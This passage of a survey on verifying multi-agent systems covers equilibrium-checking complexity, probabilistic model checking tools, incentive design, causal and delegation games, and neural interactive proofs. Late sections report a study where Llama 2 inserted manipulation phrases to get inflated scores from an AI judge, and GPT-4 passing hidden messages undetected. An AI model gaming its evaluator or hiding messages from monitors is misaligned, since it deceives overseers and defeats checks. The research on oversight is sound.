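| MEMBERSHIP | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| E-NASH | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete, as published | undecidable | PSPACE-complete |

The limit on memory also applies to deviations, so an equilibrium in the last column may no longer be one if an agent acquires more memory. The limit can also change the outcome. In a two-agent example by Hyland and colleagues, agent 2 never succeeds in any memoryless equilibrium, but a small amount of memory allows another equilibrium in which both agents succeed with probability 1/3.

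### Finite horizons and unbounded channels

Another way to make the problem manageable is to stop the game after a fixed number of steps. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) do this in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, for agents that each maximise the probability of reaching some set of states. An equilibrium always exists in such games, so they study the equivalent of MEMBERSHIP, where the strategies are given.

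Checking whether the strategies form a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. This requirement is stricter, but checking it is in PSPACE and so may be easier. The checker can look for an improvement at each point separately, and finding one is enough to reject the strategies. For a Nash equilibrium, an improvement matters only if it raises the agent's chances from the start of the game, and the checker has to work out step by step whether it does.

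The number of steps is part of the input and written in binary, so 30 digits can specify a billion steps. Rajasekaran and Vardi also let only a fixed number of agents act at a time. Otherwise the description of the game could become very large, because 20 agents with two actions each have over a million joint actions in every state.

The 2021 server example limits how many messages an inbox can hold. In *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games*, Stan, Najib and colleagues (2023) remove this limit, which gives the game infinitely many states, and ask which formulas hold in the core. This question is undecidable for almost-sure LTL goals. It becomes decidable if each agent wants only to reach or avoid certain states almost surely, and the formula is similarly simple. The algorithm does not require the channel's message-loss rate as input, as long as that rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

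### What existing tools can check

In 2021 no tool implemented the procedures of Gutierrez and colleagues. EVE, which several of them had helped to build, solves E-NASH and A-NASH for games without chance. PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, can model chance, but at that time it could check equilibria of simultaneous-move games only over a finite horizon.

*Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Parker, explains that PRISM-games looks for a social-welfare equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the single doorway encounter, this means one robot goes and the other waits, for a total of 3. The equilibrium in which both randomise has a total of only ½, so the tool would not select it, even though it is the only one with a risk of collision. In the file transfer, the tool would select communication over idling. A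 good result therefore shows what agents can achieve if they settle on the best equilibrium, whereas A-NASH also covers the worst.

The tool can also compute correlated equilibria, in which the agents coordinate through a shared random signal. If a coin toss decides which robot goes through the doorway first, neither robot gains by ignoring it. The robots never collide, and each receives 1.5 on average. Parker notes that correlated equilibria take less computation to find and can be fairer.

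Scale remains a problem. When agents move simultaneously, the tool has to solve a small game in each state repeatedly until the values converge. Compact representations that speed up the analysis of turn-based games are hard to adapt to simultaneous moves. In a 2023 overview, Parker also reports much less progress on stochastic games with partial observation than on the single-agent case.

### Changing the incentives

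Finding a bad equilibrium can also suggest a remedy. Parker describes a case in which model checking showed that an energy management protocol had weaknesses when some participants acted selfishly, and that a simple incentive scheme reduced the problem.

Hyland's Oxford thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), supervised by Wooldridge and Gutierrez, studies how to design such schemes automatically. In one of its models, agents care first about an LTL goal and then about keeping their costs low. A designer can tax particular actions, either at fixed rates or at rates that depend on what has happened so far. The thesis asks questions that resemble E-NASH and A-NASH, namely whether there is a tax scheme under which the designer's formula holds in some equilibrium, or in all of them.

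If both agents idle in the file transfer example, neither can reach its goal by changing its action alone, so each prefers the action with the lower cost. Even a small tax on idling then makes each agent prefer to communicate, so idling together is no longer an equilibrium.

Other chapters cover designers who see only part of what happens. Such a designer must write a contract that pays agents based on what the designer can observe, and must be able to verify from those observations that its goal has been met. A more general method reduces incentive design to model checking in a richer logic, so designers can use existing algorithms.

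The second half of the thesis drops the assumption of perfect rationality and models agents for whom changing their beliefs and habits takes effort. Hyland does not expect fully automatic incentive design to work for large systems soon, because it would take too much computation and nobody can yet model people and their surroundings well enough to supply the input.

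## What the methods offer multi-agent safety

Verification gives a designer a precise requirement and an answer that covers every run of a model, or every equilibrium of a game, whereas tests cover only the runs that somebody tried. An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and 43 co-authors, illustrates this limit of testing. Researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. When the two models shared a road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The simulations exposed the problem, but 40 successful runs would not have ruled it out.

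### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 report distinguishes three ways a group of agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together, like the two drivers. The sender and receiver who both idle also miscoordinate, even though neither can do better alone.

ALMANAC addresses miscoordination by training agents as a team, but any guarantee then applies to the joint strategy and not to the individual robots. In the doorway strategy described earlier, robot 1 goes first when both robots are in the same room. Another team could learn to send robot 2 first and satisfy the same formulas. If robot 1 from the first team meets robot 2 from the second in the storeroom, both set off at once and collide with probability 0.81 on the first attempt.

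Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for another. The report cites a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models exhausted the resource in nearly half of cases. Given a model of the lake and of the agents' goals, rational verification could show whether "the lake is never empty" holds in every equilibrium, in some or in none. If it holds only in some, the agents need help settling on one of those, and if it holds in none, the designer has to change the incentives.

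Collusion is cooperation that the designer does not want, usually because it harms someone outside the group. Hammond and the co-authors describe how pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude.

The core can reveal this danger where Nash equilibrium does not. Suppose two sellers each have a goal that requires both to keep prices high. Low prices, like idling in the file transfer, can then be a Nash equilibrium but are not in the core, because the two sellers can raise prices together. The same kind of agreement delivers the file, so only the choice of specification separates that good result from overcharging customers.

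The 2025 report has no section on formal verification. Its recommendations focus on testing agents together, developing technical safeguards and working with other disciplines. Its scattered comments on guarantees are mostly warnings. One is that proofs that a learning algorithm converges often assume the other agents learn in similar ways, which is unrealistic for agents from different developers.

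Agents that keep adapting may also never reach an equilibrium, in which case results that hold for every equilibrium don't apply to them. For example, Q-learning, a standard method that provably finds the best strategy for a single agent under modest conditions, can cycle when several agents use it.

Guarantees that hold for individual systems may not hold when those systems operate together. Researchers know how to add up the privacy losses when several systems use the same people's data, but they know little about how fairness guarantees combine.

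### Why agents behave as they do

A formula describes what happens on a run, but not why. If the robots' wheels never slip, robot 2 can satisfy "never collide" either by looking before it enters the doorway or by ignoring robot 1 and following a timetable that happens to keep them apart. An engineer could find out which it is doing by holding robot 1 in the doorway for an extra step. Robot 2 would wait if it looks first, but would drive into robot 1 if it follows a timetable.

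Causal games make such questions precise. A causal game is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, connected by arrows. An arrow into a chance event or a utility shows a cause, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues describe a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. The worker knows which and chooses whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, so the graph has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision.

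A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The game has three types of Nash equilibrium:

- The worker never goes to university, and the firm hires workers without a degree. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- A lazy worker stays away, and a hard worker goes with probability ½. The firm hires every graduate, and hires non-graduates with probability 4/5. The expected payoff is 4.
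- The worker always goes, and the firm hires every graduate but hires non-graduates with probability 3/5 at most. The expected payoff is 3.5.

Now suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university. The effect depends on whether this intervention comes before or after the agents choose their strategies. If it comes afterwards, the firm keeps its old strategy. In the equilibrium where nobody goes to university, the firm never meets a graduate, so its strategy could be to hire all graduates or none. The worker's expected payoff can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

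If the intervention comes first and the firm knows about it, the firm can respond. Everyone now has a degree, so the firm can't use degrees to infer temperament. Hiring yields the firm an average of ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 and rejecting yields −0.5, so it hires.

| Question | Worker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| What if we observe that the worker went to university? | 3.5 or 4 |
| What if we force the worker to go after the agents choose strategies? | −1.5 to 3.5 |
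| What if we force the worker to go before they choose? | 3.5 |
| What if, before they choose, we introduce a lottery that sends half of all workers? | 4.25 |

To represent the timing of an intervention, Hammond and colleagues add a node for each agent's decision rule and for the probabilities behind each chance event. Arrows between these extra nodes show what each agent takes into account when choosing its strategy. An early intervention changes one of the extra nodes, so it can affect other agents' strategies, while a late intervention changes only an event or decision in the original graph.

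If a developer secretly changes one agent's behaviour in a safety test, the test shows how the other agents react under their existing strategies, but not what will happen once they or their owners learn of the change and adapt.

The answers can also cover all equilibria, as in rational verification. For example, one can ask whether an intervention would raise an agent's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The 2025 report also suggests using causal games to detect goals that belong to a group but not to any of its members.

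The method requires someone to draw the right graph, and it assumes that all agents know the probabilities in the game. Answering questions about what would have happened on a particular occasion takes still more detail, because many different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. The graph also contains a fixed, finite set of decisions, so James Fox's thesis and the 2023 paper complement rather than replace research on LTL, which deals with endless runs.

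### Whether agents serve the people behind them

Agents can satisfy a specification and still serve people badly. In the file transfer, agents that communicate only half the time satisfy the specification, but the people waiting for the file will notice the delay.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the payoffs of agents from those of their principals, the people they act for. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the Autobahn and a beachfront road. The Autobahn is worth 6 and the beachfront 2, but congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the Autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront.

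| | Car 2: Autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: Autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the Autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it in the only equilibrium, and their average payoff is 3. If they took different roads, the average would be 4. Suppose each passenger has the same payoffs as their car. Each car then does the best it can for its passenger, but the passengers do worse on average than they could. The passengers might agree to toss a coin for the Autobahn, which would give each 4 on average, but the car that lost the toss would still gain by breaking the agreement.

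Sourbut and co-authors call a failure between a person and an agent a control problem, and a failure between agents a cooperation problem. Each can result from poor alignment, meaning that preferences differ, or from a lack of capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | A car takes the Autobahn although its passenger prefers the beachfront | A car takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best route |
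| **Cooperation** | Both cars want the Autobahn to themselves | The cars cannot plan or communicate well enough to avoid congestion |

To measure how well an agent is aligned with its principal, the researchers first rescale both sets of payoffs, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 10 or adding 5 to each does not change its preferences. They then calculate the distance d between the rescaled payoffs and define alignment as 1 − d/2, so identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

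An agent's capability is the share of the available gain that it obtains, given what the others do. If car 2 takes the Autobahn, car 1 can get a payoff of 2 or 3. If car 1 chooses either option with equal probability, it gets 2.5 on average, so its capability is 0.5.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if every agent scores 1 on both measures, the principals' loss can be arbitrarily large in the game's only equilibrium. The 2025 report makes a similar point under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough". Good outcomes generally require solving all four problems in the table.

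Rational verification takes the agents' goals as given, so it cannot reveal that those goals differ from what people want. The measures of alignment could help detect such differences, and the 2024 paper also explores how to estimate them from limited observations. But the measures apply to games with a finite table of payoffs and would need adapting to goals about endless runs. The 2025 report, which Hammond also led, describes this kind of approach as computationally demanding and not yet convincingly shown to be useful in practice.

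### Questioning agents that nobody can model

Model checking the doorway requires listing only ten states, but a large language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 fragments. Rational verification at this scale would take far too much computation even with a complete model of the system, and some of its questions are undecidable when agents maximise their chances of success.

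Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study an alternative in which a trusted but weaker verifier questions one or more powerful, untrusted provers. The verifier and provers are all neural networks. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where the prover may have unlimited computing power. *MIP\*=RE* (2020) explains how a limited verifier can still reject false claims with high confidence by choosing its questions at random and in response to earlier answers.

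The standard example concerns two graphs, networks of points joined by lines. They are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose that a prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic:

1. The verifier secretly picks A or B with equal probability.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to identify the original graph.

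If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are, the shuffled graph could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The probability that it guesses correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The verifier never has to compare the graphs itself.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) tests agents built on language models on this problem, using seven pairs of non-isomorphic graphs and a limit of 600 seconds per run. Some of the test graphs combine the Shrikhande graph and the 4 × 4 rook graph. Each of these two has 16 points, every point has six neighbours, and any two points have exactly two neighbours in common. But a point's six neighbours form a ring in the Shrikhande graph and two separate triangles in the rook graph. If all the points start with the same information, a basic graph neural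 network, which repeatedly combines information from neighbouring points, would need help from a stronger prover to tell the two graphs apart.

Hammond and Adam-Day build on prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. Broadly, the verifier gains by reaching the right verdict, while a prover may gain by persuading it of a particular verdict, right or wrong. Training therefore has to produce a verifier that a self-interested prover cannot easily mislead. Hammond and Adam-Day compare several new protocols with older ones theoretically, then test them on a toy version of the graph problem and on code validation, in which language models judge whether a program is correct.

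Questioning can help a weak verifier check code. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with 0 as its best guess and replaces it only when it finds something larger. For the list −3, −1, it wrongly returns 0. A weak verifier might overlook this error, but can easily check it if a prover points out the list. Correctness is harder to establish because no single input can prove it. If a capable prover has a strong incentive to find a bug and fails, that is evidence, but not proof, that the program is correct.

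In the classical graph protocol, the one-in-a-million bound holds for every possible prover, because it follows from the secret choice and the shuffling. If the verifier's method of questioning comes from training, researchers generally have to estimate how often the verifier rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones. If it accepts none of 1,000 false claims from a prover, its rate of accepting false claims is below about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This estimate applies only to that prover and that kind of problem, and a stronger prover might succeed more often. Even at a rate of 0.3 per cent, a prover that makes 1,000 independent false claims has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

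An experiment in the 2025 report shows how a prover might exploit a weak verifier. The researchers trained the language model Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest score on a scale from 0 to 10. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it inserted such a phrase in about 4 per cent of cases and obtained scores of 1,000. It never tried this when told that the scorer was human. Further training with the flawed scores as rewards made the attempts more common.

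A second prover can help by exposing the first one's errors, unless the two collude. Motwani and colleagues (2024), cited by Hammond and co-authors, found that GPT-4 could pass a hidden message to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time. Newer models may be better at it. Few studies have examined how well oversight schemes withstand collusion, according to the 2025 report.

### From the model to the deployed system

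Even a strong proof covers only the model. For example, two agents may be able to hide messages in ordinary text, as GPT-4 did, while the model leaves out that channel. A theorem about that model would not establish what the agents could do together.

Proofs about an agent's software do not by themselves verify what the agent has learned. For example, a proof that the software running a neural network never reads outside its own memory would hold whatever numbers training had stored in the network, so it would apply equally to a helpful agent and a harmful one. A proof about behaviour would have to cover those numbers and the people and other agents that the network deals with. It would also need a formal definition of the behaviour, which is harder to write for "the user has a false belief because of the agent" than for "Robot 1 is in the doorway".

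Verified software can still limit what agents can do. If a gate at the doorway admits one robot at a time, a proof about its control program could establish "never collide" for every strategy, whether or not the robots share a goal or have reached an equilibrium. The proof would assume that the sensors work and that there is no other way in. The gate cannot make the robots deliver parcels, so whether the delivery formula holds would still depend on what they have learned.
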